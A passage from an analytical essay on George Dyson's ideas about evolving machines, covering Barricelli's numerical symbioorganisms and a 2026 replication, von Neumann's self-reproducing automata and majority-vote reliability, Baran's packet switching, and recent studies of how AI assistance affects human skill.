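Barricelli followed that line in a 1956 run. At generation 200 he added numbers from a parallel world, and by generation 600 a single species with a few varieties filled the ring. All its genes were multiples of 3. At generation 1,100 almost the whole ring was in disorder. The species either survived in one small area or was reintroduced in an exchange with another world. It then grew more complex. After generation 1,600 all its genes were multiples of 6, and after generation 1,800 it had settled into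 a repeating pattern 72 genes long. It changed more slowly from then until Barricelli stopped the run at generation 5,000.

To find out whether the later organisms had improved, Barricelli put organisms from different stages in the same ring. The generation-5,000 form of the main line completely replaced the generation-1,800 form in fewer than 30 generations. In a second test, a related organism from generation 4,000 replaced its ancestor from generation 2,500 in 35 generations. In a third, the generation-5,000 form defeated two rivals at once. These tests are the best evidence in the 1962 paper that the organisms had adapted, because they compare the organisms directly. However, they measure only how well the organisms could compete under the norms in which they had evolved.

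The ancestor and descendant in the second test belonged to a line that Barricelli called QS. This line arose when an organism of the main line, Q, united with another species, S, so that Q genes and S genes alternated along the pattern. QS is the clearest case in the run of two established organisms merging into a larger one. It lasted a long time, but after generation 4,000 the Q organisms that had not joined with S spread through every world and eliminated it.

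Many unrelated symbioorganisms had formed, but competition removed all but one line, so by the end every surviving organism was related to the others. Someone who looked only at generation 5,000 might have concluded that a lucky accident had produced a single ancestor. Barricelli inferred that life could have begun more than once even though all known life is related.

He also compared mutation and crossing as sources of new varieties. Several hundred thousand mutations occurred during the parallel runs, but only a small fraction produced a variety that could compete. According to a passage that Dyson quotes, most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, although mutations were much more frequent. This is probably because a mutation inserts a number that depends on the distance between two cells, whether or not it suits the rest of the pattern, while crossing brings in a number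 that already works in a similar pattern.

Dyson concludes that progress came "not so much through chance mutation as through sex". Crossing did produce most of the successful varieties, but it only rearranges existing genes. Mutation replaced every gene in the main line several times during the run, and without it there would soon have been nothing new to exchange. Barricelli gives both a central role in his 1962 paper.

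The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli* also credits him with observing long periods in which a dominant species hardly changed and then was suddenly replaced. Biologists later described a similar pattern in the fossil record and called it punctuated equilibrium. A simple explanation for the quiet periods is that the ring had become homogeneous. Once a dominant pattern had collided with all its rivals, few collisions were left that could change it.

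### Giving the numbers something to do

Barricelli's symbioorganisms had a genotype but hardly any phenotype. Their numbers only determined where the next numbers would go. However complicated a pattern became, it could only get better at occupying cells. Barricelli recognised the problem and wrote that "we must give the genes some toy bricks to play with", meaning material that the genes could organise and use in competition with one another.

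Barricelli chose the game Tac Tix, which Martin Gardner had described in *Scientific American* in 1958. Two players take turns removing adjacent counters from a row or column of a small square grid, and the player who takes the last counter loses. Barricelli wrote a program for the IBM 704 that read the numbers of a symbioorganism as a strategy for the game. When two symbioorganisms competed for the same place, they played a game, and the winner reproduced. The numbers were now a full genotype, with the moves as their phenotype.

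Barricelli began these experiments at New York University in the autumn of 1959 and continued them at the Brookhaven National Laboratory in the summer of 1960. The quality of play improved slightly but significantly over 2,300 generations. A parasite also appeared that never learned to play well. It depended on its hosts to win games and spread it to new hosts, and it injured them without destroying them.

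The game experiments countered the objection that the numbers could only copy themselves, because selection had now improved their performance at a task. But Barricelli himself had chosen the task, written the program that turned numbers into moves, and decided that winning should lead to reproduction. He published his last paper on symbioorganisms in 1987. Taylor (2022), in *Barricelli's final paper on Artificial Life available here!*, gives its title, which refers to the prospect of symbioorganisms "capable of developing a language and technology of their own".

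### The replication of 2026

In March 2026, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, who had met at a workshop in Copenhagen, reported in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* on their attempt to repeat Barricelli's work. They rewrote his system as he had described it in 1957 and published the code. In one set of runs, they placed ten random numbers in the middle of an empty ring of 256 cells and applied the copying norm for 512 generations, with the collision norm that allows no mutation. Repeating patterns formed, as they had for Barricelli.

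The group also compared sparse and crowded starting conditions. From a sparse start, the population grew gradually as numbers spread into empty space. From a crowded start, it collapsed almost at once because so many different numbers collided, then recovered.

Barricelli had speculated that a two-dimensional world would behave similarly, but apparently never published an example. Ashford and colleagues built one by putting a pair of numbers in each cell, one for the horizontal move and one for the vertical. They joined opposite edges of the grid, left 80 per cent of the cells empty and applied the same copying norm. The scattered pairs soon organised themselves into dense fields of repeating patterns, with waves passing through them. The group judged these results by eye and did not measure how well any pattern reproduced or competed.

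The replication confirms that Barricelli's norms produce organised patterns from disorder, in a wider range of worlds than he could try. His more ambitious claims, that later organisms outcompete earlier ones and that crossing produces most of the successful varieties, still depend mainly on his own reports. Ashford and colleagues write that his papers lack a rigorous analysis of the dynamics, but they did not count stable patterns over time either. They only outlined an experiment on self-repair, in which a single stray number would collide with a symbioorganism.

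### Cooperation as a starting condition

Barricelli's copying norm prevented anything from evolving except by symbiosis, so his experiments could not demonstrate "that organisms evolved by symbiosis and cooperation", although a profile in Nautilus credits him with this. Barricelli was open about the restriction, and the summary of the 1954 paper describes reproduction rules "that make symbiosis (or utilitarian association) necessary". If no number can multiply alone, every population that grows will contain different numbers that depend on one another, so finding such populations is no evidence that cooperation is better than independence.

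Barricelli compared numbers that needed others to multiply with numbers that could multiply alone, which never formed anything complex. But he reported that failure for only one set of rules, and such numbers might do better under another. A stronger test would put both methods in the same world, where a number could multiply slowly alone or faster with others, and track which kind of population took over. Later program worlds such as Tierra, in which each program contains instructions for copying itself, come closer to testing independent reproduction.

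Barricelli could defend his choice by pointing to chemistry. Many molecules form only when others speed up the reaction, so mutual dependence may have been normal before there were cells. If so, his norm imitates a real constraint, and it was reasonable to explore its consequences. But he was too confident in arguing that symbiogenesis had probably occurred on every planet or moon with enough linked reactions of this kind, and that neither the cold of Uranus's moons nor the heat of Mercury ruled it out. His experiments show that the process is possible under suitable rules, but they cannot show how often such rules hold in nature.

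Much of what Barricelli observed was nevertheless a real discovery about his system. The norms describe what happens to single numbers, not to patterns, parents or hosts, and they don't cover damage, so nobody could find crossing, parasitism or self-repair just by reading them. These behaviours followed from the cooperation he had assumed. They support a modest form of the first step in Dyson's argument, which is that when simple copying things depend on one another, they can join into larger units that reproduce and compete as wholes, without anyone designing the units.

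The experiments give less support to the idea of evolution without a designer. Although Barricelli did not design the symbioorganisms, he designed their world and changed it whenever evolution stopped. Dyson remarks that Barricelli "played God, on a very small scale". A computer network might supply some of what Barricelli had to arrange by hand, since it consists of many different machines that constantly exchange code. But variety and exchange were not enough in his own later attempts. He found that his method was more likely than not to fail unless he reused the same combination of norms, and he wrote that he did not yet sufficiently understand why that combination had worked.

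## Von Neumann on self-reproduction, unreliable parts and complexity

Barricelli's numbers could copy themselves because he had written copying into their rules. John von Neumann, on whose Princeton computer Barricelli worked, took on the harder problem of how a machine could build another machine like itself out of simple parts. If that were impossible, machines could never evolve as Dyson describes. Dyson's account also requires a large system to keep working while its parts fail, and von Neumann worked out when that can happen. He also conjectured that a sufficiently complicated object may have no description simpler than itself, which bears on Dyson's suggestion that people might not comprehend a networked intelligence.

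### A machine that builds itself

Von Neumann began with a puzzle in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Yet a machine that makes another machine seems to need a complete plan of the product, as well as equipment to carry out the plan. It should therefore be more complicated than anything it makes, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

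To resolve the puzzle, von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir full of floating spare parts. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough. He had described eight to a few friends that June. The logician Arthur Burks reconstructed the list from their notes and memories when he edited von Neumann's posthumous book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Four of the eight handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a tool that joins parts and a tool that cuts them apart. Von Neumann left out fuel and energy, intending to add them later.

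The machine consists of three units and a description:

- The constructor reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- The copier duplicates any description without carrying it out.
- The controller switches the other two on at the right times.
- The description specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller. It takes the form of a chain of girders, on which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.

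One cycle of reproduction runs as follows:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has an empty slot for a description.
2. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second copy of the description.
3. The controller puts this copy into the slot.
4. The controller releases the new machine, which can now begin a cycle of its own.

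None of the three units can reproduce by itself. In a 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois, von Neumann had the copier work before the constructor, but the result was the same.

### Why the machine uses its description twice

The constructor interprets the description as a set of instructions, while the copier duplicates it as a string of marks. If the machine only interpreted the description, its offspring would have no description and could not reproduce. Adding a description of the description would not help, because that would need its own description, and so on without end.

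In the second version of the design, which von Neumann laid out on a grid of squares, the problem is one of size. The description needs at least two squares for every square of the area it describes, plus twelve, so it can't fit inside that area. A machine covering 1,000 squares, for example, needs a description of at least 2,012. Copying avoids this problem because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length, one mark at a time.

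Von Neumann also asked why the copier shouldn't copy the machine itself. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to stimulate it and watch the response. In a working machine, this could set off other parts and change what the copier was examining. The description is inert, so the copier can read it without changing it.

Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He compared the description to a gene, but thought a natural gene probably holds only "general cues" and not a complete plan.

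### How a change is inherited

Suppose the machine has an extra unit, F, that plays no part in reproduction, and that the description includes F. An accident then changes the description so that it specifies a different unit, F′, in place of F. The parent still has F, because nothing has rebuilt it. But its constructor follows the altered description and gives the offspring F′, and its copier passes that description on, so the grandchildren will have F′ too.

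If the accident damages F itself, the offspring will still have a sound F, because the description still specifies one. Inheritance in this design is therefore not Lamarckian. An error in the part of the description that covers the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the next generation sterile. Von Neumann thought self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations, since otherwise a growing crystal would count as self-reproducing.

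Evolution was von Neumann's purpose from the start. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) write in *Digital Genesis* that he wanted machines that could survive some mutations and pass them on, and so take part in evolution. His design provides inheritance and a source of variation, and selection would occur if, for instance, some varieties collected scarce parts faster.

### Possible in principle, but not self-starting

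Von Neumann began the grid version in the autumn of 1952, after the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that a grid would be easier to handle mathematically. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes state according to the states of its neighbours. He worked on the manuscript for about a year and left it unfinished when he died in 1957. Burks corrected the errors and completed the design. Taylor and colleagues note that the machine had not run on any computer when von Neumann died.

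The finished design proves that a machine can make another as complicated as itself. It gives no reason to expect such a machine to appear unaided, because von Neumann and Burks worked out every part of it. Von Neumann treated these as separate questions. He called the existence of living things "a miracle of the first magnitude", and said that self-reproduction explains why there are many of them once there is one. He believed that machines below some minimum size can build only simpler machines. He guessed that the minimum was millions of parts, though he admitted he had no good estimate. Parts drifting in a reservoir would hardly ever come together by chance into a machine of that size.

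Von Neumann also left open whether his machines would evolve towards greater efficiency, because he had no exact definition of efficiency. The constructor can build something larger than itself, but only from a larger description. Mutation might supply that description a little at a time, but von Neumann did not show that it would.

Dyson named his 2009 essay in Make after von Neumann's book. He argued that machines are increasingly made by other machines rather than by people, so the economy now produces "increasingly self-reproducing goods". His evidence was falling prices. Five kilobytes of computer memory cost about $100,000 in 1947, and the equivalent cost a hundredth of a cent in 2009.

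Cheap memory shows how far automation has gone, but it does not show that machines have completed von Neumann's cycle of self-reproduction. Modern industry has most of the parts the cycle needs. A computer-controlled machine tool is a constructor that works from a description, and any computer can copy the file that holds the description. But people still decide what to build and when, which is the controller's job in von Neumann's scheme, and they write most of the changes to the files, which correspond to mutations.

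### Majority votes among unreliable parts

Any very large system has to cope with failures. In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann estimated that a human brain has ten billion neurons, each firing about ten times a second for sixty years, or 2 × 10^20 firings in a lifetime. If a single misfire were fatal, the chance of a misfire would have to be about 1 in 2 × 10^20, and he doubted that neurons were nearly that reliable. Engineers of the time built computers to stop at the first error so that somebody could find it. Von Neumann concluded that an organism must be able to keep working despite its errors.

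Von Neumann worked out one way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts in lectures at the California Institute of Technology, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), published in 1956. The basic component takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the majority answer. Suppose the inputs come from three copies of the same machine, so all three should agree, but each is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. The voting component itself fails with probability e, giving the opposite of the majority answer.

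The majority is wrong in two cases. Exactly two inputs can be wrong, which has probability 3h²(1 − h), because there are three possible pairs. Or all three can be wrong, which has probability h³. Together these come to

M = 3h² − 2h³.

The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the component works, or if the majority is right and the component fails. The probability of an error in the output is therefore

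(1 − e)M + e(1 − M) = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³).

If machines are wrong 5 per cent of the time (h = 0.05) and voting components fail 1 per cent of the time (e = 0.01), then M is 0.00725 and the output error is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 0.017. A second vote can combine three such outputs, each from its own three machines. Using 0.017 as the new h gives an error of about 0.011. Nine machines and four voting components therefore cut the error from 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

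Further rounds bring little improvement. The error settles at about 0.0103 and can never fall below 0.01, because the last voting component can fail like any other.

Voting stops helping altogether if the components are too poor. The error settles where a vote leaves it unchanged, that is, where the output error equals h. One such point is always h = ½, where the answer is no better than a coin toss. The others are

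h = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))).

They differ from ½ only if e is less than 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Above that threshold, each round makes good answers worse. With e = 0.2, if the machines start with an error of 0.05, the output error rises to about 0.20, then 0.26, then 0.30, and approaches 0.5.

The threshold applies only to votes on inputs that should agree. In a real calculation, components also combine inputs that should differ, and errors accumulate. Von Neumann's first general construction, which alternates calculating with voting, works only if e is below 0.0073, so the components in the example would be too unreliable. The construction also roughly triples the number of components for each extra step in the calculation, and he called it impractical.

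Von Neumann's better method sends each message along a bundle of many wires and reads it as a yes if nearly all of them carry a signal, so no single component determines the result. With enough wires and sufficiently reliable components, the designer can make the chance of error as small as desired.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, however, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Gács (1986) adds that stored information decays and needs active maintenance throughout a calculation, so reliable computing with unreliable parts requires a great many components working in parallel.

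Dyson makes the related claim that evolving codes need "flexibility and redundancy" to survive in a noisy world. Von Neumann's calculation supports him on survival, but a vote only protects an answer that most of the machines already get right. If none of them can solve a problem, polling more of them will not solve it, so redundancy can keep a network running without making it more intelligent.

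### When identical machines fail together

The calculation depends on errors being independent, a condition von Neumann stated. When one wire splits into three, all three carry the same error, so his design shuffles the wires in a bundle before the next vote to satisfy this condition.

When three computers run the same program, random faults in their circuits may occur at different times, but a mistake in the program gives all three the same wrong answer. The next table uses the figures from the example and changes only the share of each machine's errors that comes from a cause common to all the machines.

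| Errors with a common cause | One machine | After one vote | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| One fifth | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| All | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

If even a fifth of the errors are common to all the machines, the second round of voting helps very little. If all the errors are common, voting is less reliable than using a single machine, because the voting components add failures of their own.

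Princeton's computer is an early example. Dyson quotes its chief engineer, Julian Bigelow, on a calculation for the hydrogen bomb that ran day and night for about sixty days in the summer of 1951. The team ran many of the intermediate calculations twice and found only about half a dozen errors. Repetition was a good test for faulty vacuum tubes, but it could not have exposed a mistake in the program, which would have given the same wrong result both times.

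In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its first flight. It carried two navigation units so one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, and both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other when a number grew too large for the space the program allowed for it.

Dyson measures the success of code by how widely it spreads, which creates a difficulty for his account. A program that runs on millions of machines gives all of them the same weaknesses, so the selection he describes can remove the independence between failures that makes a large network robust. A network with many different programs would be safer, provided their programmers did not all make the same mistakes.

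After the 1948 lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss raised a broader doubt. He said that the nervous system recovers from injuries that nothing could have foreseen, and asked how anyone could build in all the remedies. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only the general kind of error. Armour plate that withstands impacts up to a certain strength, for example, will stop a new type of shell as well as an old one. But he declined to say how evolution had arrived at such protection, and a network without a designer would have to arrive at it in some similar way.

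Von Neumann thought that an organism that survives its own errors probably needs parts that can act independently and take control in an emergency. But in the Illinois lectures he warned that such parts may stop cooperating and start working against one another.

### The complexity conjecture

The third idea is much less definite. McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that somebody can describe completely in a finite number of words. Von Neumann asked whether such a description is always practical. Describing how to recognise a triangle with straight sides is easy, but the description gets longer if it has to cover triangles with curved sides, gaps in their sides, or only some shading to suggest them. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of recognising that any two things look alike.

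Von Neumann suspected that nobody could write out the general rule in a reasonable space, and that the simplest way to state it might be to give the wiring of the visual part of the brain. In such cases, he said, an object might be "the simplest description of itself".

Von Neumann put the point more strongly in Illinois, where he claimed that it is easier to build a sufficiently complicated thing than to say what it will do, while the reverse is true of simple things. He presented this as a slightly twisted version of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel.

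Burks could not find any such theorem, so he wrote to Gödel, whose reply he printed in von Neumann's book. Gödel could only guess what von Neumann had meant. He first suggested his own proof that nobody can define truth for a sufficiently rich language within that language. It follows that an account of what a mechanism does may need more abstract terms than an account of how it is built. But this "implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary", Gödel wrote, and the account of what it does might even be shorter.

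Gödel thought that Alan Turing's universal machine came closer to the idea that a machine can take longer to describe than to build. The universal machine has a fixed design and can carry out any computation, given the right instructions. Turing had proved that no general method can tell, for every set of instructions, whether the machine will ever stop. A complete account of its behaviour would therefore have to list infinitely many cases, although the machine itself is finite. If the universal machine is the extreme case, other complicated machines might also take longer to describe than to build. Neither von Neumann nor Gödel proved this conjecture, and von Neumann had no agreed measure of complexity with which to state it exactly.

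The conjecture is plausible only for descriptions that let somebody work out what a machine will do without running it. Otherwise, the blueprint plus the instruction "build this machine and watch it" would count as a description of the machine's behaviour, and it would be hardly longer than the blueprint alone. The conjecture also concerns only complete descriptions. Engineers can often predict the one thing they need to know about a machine, such as whether it will overheat, without predicting everything else.

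The conjecture fits Dyson's view that it would be presumptuous to expect to comprehend a networked intelligence, but it doesn't establish it. A system with no short complete description can still be tested and partly explained.

### Brains and networks in von Neumann's last years

According to Weber's review in the Los Angeles Times, Dyson also speculated that by the time von Neumann died, he had looked well beyond computers that do one calculation at a time and was considering a far more complex network that might come closer to simulating the mind.

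Von Neumann's writings partly support this. In 1948 he predicted that logic would have to become more like neurology to deal with very complicated machines. A year later he argued that the brain probably does not store its memories in switches the way the early computer ENIAC did, and that nobody knew where it kept them. In 1952 he planned a model of self-reproduction based on continuous quantities instead of separate squares. He spent much of 1955 and 1956 writing *The Computer and the Brain*, which came out after his death.

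In von Neumann's lectures of 1948 to 1952, however, a network is always the wiring inside a single brain or machine. Dyson himself extended the idea to a worldwide network of separate computers, with their users as working parts.

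## How software spreads through networks and the people who use them

Dyson's history of software begins with the order codes of the Princeton computer, which were elementary instructions such as "add these two numbers" or "store the result here". Von Neumann, Burks and their colleague Herman Goldstine worked out the codes before the machine existed. In the chapter on Edge, Dyson treats the codes as an alphabet. He describes the rest of the history as a series of unions between simpler pieces, like the unions Barricelli had looked for among his numbers.

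### From order codes to operating systems

Programmers built software in stages, each time using pieces that already worked. They first combined order codes into subroutines, short sequences that do one job and can be reused in many programs. They then developed languages such as Fortran, which let engineers write a formula instead of a long string of machine instructions. By the 1960s they had written operating systems, which share out a computer's memory and run its other programs.

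In Dyson's account, software succeeded along with the machines that ran it. He quotes John Backus, the principal author of Fortran, who said that some programming systems succeeded because many machines could run them. Customers, in turn, wanted machines that could run the popular languages. A system on many machines attracted more programs, and those programs helped to sell more machines. Such a system can win because of its early lead, even if a rival is better.

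Dyson gives figures for the growth that followed. IBM's model 650 computer came with 6,000 lines of code in 1954. The first release of OS/360, in 1966, had just under 400,000 instructions, and it grew to 2 million by the early 1970s. If lines and instructions are roughly comparable, the size doubled about every two years from 1954 to 1966. The major manufacturers' system software grew at about the same rate, from 1 million lines in 1959 to 100 million in 1972.

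The world's computer memory also grew, from about 1,000 megabytes in 1966, at $4.00 a byte, to 10,000 megabytes in 1971, at $1.20 a byte. At those prices, all of it would have cost $4 billion in 1966 and $12 billion in 1971, so people were spending heavily to make room for more code.

These figures show that software grew, but to show that it evolved, Dyson would also need to know how many programs disappeared and how the survivors differed from them. He names successful systems, such as OS/360, MS-DOS and UNIX, but does not count the programs that disappeared.

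Dyson divides the history into three stages. In the first, new kinds of software appeared about as often as IBM brought out new mainframes. In the second, which began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, people exchanged programs on floppy disks. The third began when packet switching let people send code directly from one computer to another.

### Baran's network without a centre

Paul Baran worked on packet switching at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, which wanted a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. He described his design in *On Distributed Communications* (1964). According to Living Internet's *Packet Switching*, the British computer scientist Donald Davies invented the same technique independently a few years later.

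In a star-shaped network, every message passes through a central station, so losing that station cuts off all the others. Baran proposed a mesh, in which each station is linked to several neighbours. He measured redundancy as the ratio of the number of links to the minimum needed to connect all the stations, and he called that minimum level one. A square grid has a level of about two. An 18-by-18 grid, for example, has 612 links, but 323 would be enough to connect its stations.

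Baran simulated attacks on a network of 324 stations, giving each station the same chance of destruction. He counted the surviving stations that could still communicate with the largest surviving group. If each station has a 50 per cent chance of destruction, no design can be expected to save more than half of them. Baran found that a redundancy level of about three came close to this limit even under very heavy attack, and that further links added little. Beyond a certain point, however, the network broke up quickly.

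He also considered an enemy who tries to cut the network in two by destroying all 32 links along a line. If each weapon has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, the enemy needs nine weapons for each link, or 288 in all, for a better than 90 per cent chance of success. The probability that a link survives nine weapons is (1/2)^9, or about 0.002, so the chance that all 32 are destroyed is about 0.998^32, or 94 per cent.

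Redundant routes are of little use unless messages can switch between them. Baran tested a network with three fixed, separate routes between each pair of stations and found that even slightly unreliable stations caused a marked loss of communication. Suppose each route passes through nine intermediate stations and each station has an 80 per cent chance of working. A single route works with probability 0.8^9, or 13 per cent, and at least one of the three works only 35 per cent of the time. With flexible switching, a message can use the working parts of several broken routes.

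Baran therefore divided messages into standard blocks of perhaps 1,024 bits, which engineers now call packets. Each block carries its destination, its origin and a counter, the handover number, which starts at zero and goes up by one at every relay. The blocks travel as follows:

1. Each station has a table with a row for every other station and a column for each of its own links. The entries show how many relays blocks from that station have recently needed to arrive by each link.
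2. When a block for station C arrives, the station sends it out on the link with the lowest entry in C's row. This assumes that a short route from C is also a short route to C.
3. If that link is busy or broken, the station uses the next best one instead of waiting. Baran called this "hot-potato" routing.
4. The station keeps its table up to date by moving each entry part of the way towards the handover number of the latest block.

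Suppose C's row shows 4 for the first link and 5 for the second. Damage farther away then forces blocks from C that use the first link to take 8 relays. If the first link's entry moves a quarter of the way toward 8 with each block, it rises to 5 after one block and 5.75 after two, and the station switches to the second link. Stations can adjust their routes this way without a map of the network or orders from a central office.

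In a simulation of 49 stations that started with blank tables, traffic was following efficient routes within half a second of simulated time. The Internet uses different routing rules, but it also sends messages in blocks and has each router select the next step.

### What packet switching did for code

According to Mateosian's review, Baran matters to Dyson's argument because his scheme provides the distributed control and room for growth that a global intelligence would need. New machines can join without overloading a central exchange, and a block can carry part of a program as easily as part of a letter.

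At Wake Forest, Dyson added an argument about variety, which Barricelli had needed to keep evolution going. He called the memory of a single computer flat and said that the Internet gives code many more directions to move in.

But packet switching only transports code. A station passes on a block without running the program inside it, and the block does not multiply on the way. For two programs to combine, a receiving computer has to store and run them, and usually a person has decided that it should. Even though the routing has no centre, one company can send the same program to millions of machines, so control can remain concentrated elsewhere in the system.

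### Evolution, breeding or design

Dyson argues that software corresponds to DNA, which also needs a host. This is his reply to the objection that people design and copy software. He adds that a long series of steps separates DNA from a grown body, and he compares these steps to a computer unpacking a compressed file, with each program restoring the next until the whole system can run.

Dyson could try to meet the remaining objection, about design, with a point from his Wake Forest speech, where he said that recombination does "the real heavy lifting in evolution". Programmers do take part of one program and link it to part of another. But sexual reproduction shuffles genes without regard to what the offspring will need, while a programmer picks code because it does something useful.

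Barricelli used numbers because he wanted entities that could evolve only by mutation and selection, and he thought experiments on viruses or bacteria would leave room for Lamarckian explanations. Commercial software does not meet that requirement, because programmers correct it in response to experience. It is therefore weaker evidence of evolution without design than Barricelli's numbers.

Software also differs from living things in how it inherits traits. Dyson's example of successful code is VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program of 1979. Within a few years a rival, Lotus 1-2-3, had driven it off the market. Lotus's programmers wrote new code but kept the idea of a grid that recalculates itself. They reproduced the phenotype (what the program does) without copying the genotype (its code), which is impossible in animal breeding. Dyson also said that some subroutines written at Princeton were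 still "running everywhere". The Princeton machine's instructions would not work on a modern laptop, so people must usually have remembered the methods and written new code for them.

Dyson's case is better on selection. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguished breeders who work towards a plan from owners who just keep their best animals. He called the owners' practice unconscious selection and thought it had greatly changed the King Charles spaniel without anyone intending it. Most people choose software in the same way. Someone buys a spreadsheet program to do the accounts, with no plan for how software should develop. Investors add to the effect. Dyson said at Wake Forest that successful code attracts money, which pays for more code.

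Companies also select without fully understanding what they are selecting. They show two versions of a web page to different users and keep the one that gets more clicks. Somebody usually wrote both versions, but no one needs to be able to explain why the chosen one works.

Harmful code spreads in a way that is closer to natural selection, because the owners of the computers it infects do not want it. In 1988 a worm written by a student, Robert Morris, copied itself to thousands of computers. But Morris had designed the worm, and its copies did not evolve into anything better.

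Breeding is therefore a closer comparison than natural selection. The breeding comparison supports Dyson's view that nobody planned the mix of software now in use, but not the idea that the programs arose without designers.

### Dependence and the loss of freedom

Dyson thought that computers were changing people's lives, much as breeding cows changes the life of a farmer, who has to milk them every day. In *Darwin Among the Machines* he argues that whatever makes networks easier for people to operate also makes it easier for networks "to operate human beings". This takes no force, because "symbiosis operates by way of positive rewards".

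A navigation app shows how people can come to depend on software that directs them. The app finds a route and tells the driver where to turn. Because it saves time, the driver keeps using it and has less reason to learn the roads. The company that runs the app can then direct thousands of cars. Dyson's wording leaves out this company, which chooses what the app recommends and can change those recommendations. Drivers who depend on the app therefore depend partly on the people who run it.

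In a 1988 essay about apes that imitate one another's songs, the computer designer Danny Hillis described how such a partnership might begin. At first, catchy songs spread without helping the apes. Later, some songs became attached to particular situations, such as finding food, and apes that listened to them gained useful information. From then on, apes that were better at remembering songs had an advantage. This thought experiment shows how people could come to need something they first copied for its appeal.

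Suber preferred this picture of mutual dependence to stories about robots that rival humanity. Dyson was less comfortable with it. He told Salon that the arrival of multicellular life had ended the freedom of single cells, and added that "whether it is good or bad completely depends on how you look at it". He thought people naturally felt threatened because they are loyal to their own form of life.

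The comparison with cells helps because biologists can say what the cells lost. A free-living cell can found a line of descendants by dividing, but most cells in an animal can do so only within the body, and their lines die with it. A skin cell contributes to the next generation only by helping the body that carries the eggs or sperm.

People have not lost their independence in that sense. The network does not control whether they have children, and they can belong to several groups at once and leave most of them. But they can lose the practical ability to live without the network, as when a bank closes a town's last branch because most customers pay online. Even people who never chose to use the network then have to rely on it.

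### The fear of atrophy

Dyson told his Wake Forest audience that the real danger was that people would become less intelligent, not that machines would become more so. He argued that people learn most of their intelligence from their culture, and that it could "very quickly start to atrophy if life becomes too easy". In a passage that Cohen quotes, Dyson suggests that human language and intelligence may become subsidiary or be left behind. His own example was the kayak, whose 10,000-year-old design tradition he told Salon he wanted to save.

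Inherited intelligence would take many generations to change, but a culture can lose a skill in a single generation if nobody learns it. Researchers have recently begun to test a small part of this fear by giving people AI tools, taking the tools away and measuring what people can do without them.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes one of the largest trials, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without it. Students with a tutor designed to make them work through the problems scored 127 per cent higher than the control group in practice and did no worse in the exam.

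*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with adults in the United States. Some participants had the chatbot GPT-5 beside their questions, while others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave everyone the same three questions. The questions covered fractions in the first two experiments and reading comprehension in the third.

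The AI company Anthropic published a similar trial with 52 software developers, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, either with AI help or by hand, and then took a quiz. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the gap between the two groups' quiz scores as 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

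The table shows the average share of correct answers once the AI was gone.

| Task | People analysed | Earlier had AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |
| Programming quiz | 52 | 50% | 67% |

The first result probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking the AI. They kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of the 163 in the control group. In the second experiment, they selected participants using a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

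Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a question, as a sign of giving up. In the reading experiment, former AI users skipped 8 per cent of the questions and the others 1 per cent. In the second fractions experiment, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers. These participants later solved 65 per cent of the test problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those in the AI group who reported not using it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, although neither group had help. Differences in ability or motivation probably explain part of that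 gap.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a weaker effect among 124 people who solved logic puzzles. Their "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a few points. All three groups became faster at placing objects correctly, by 1.95 objects a minute without help, 1.66 when help deducted more points and 1.32 when it deducted fewer. The difference between the first and last groups was only weak evidence of an effect, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ. The people who spent more time working alone before asking for help tended to improve most.

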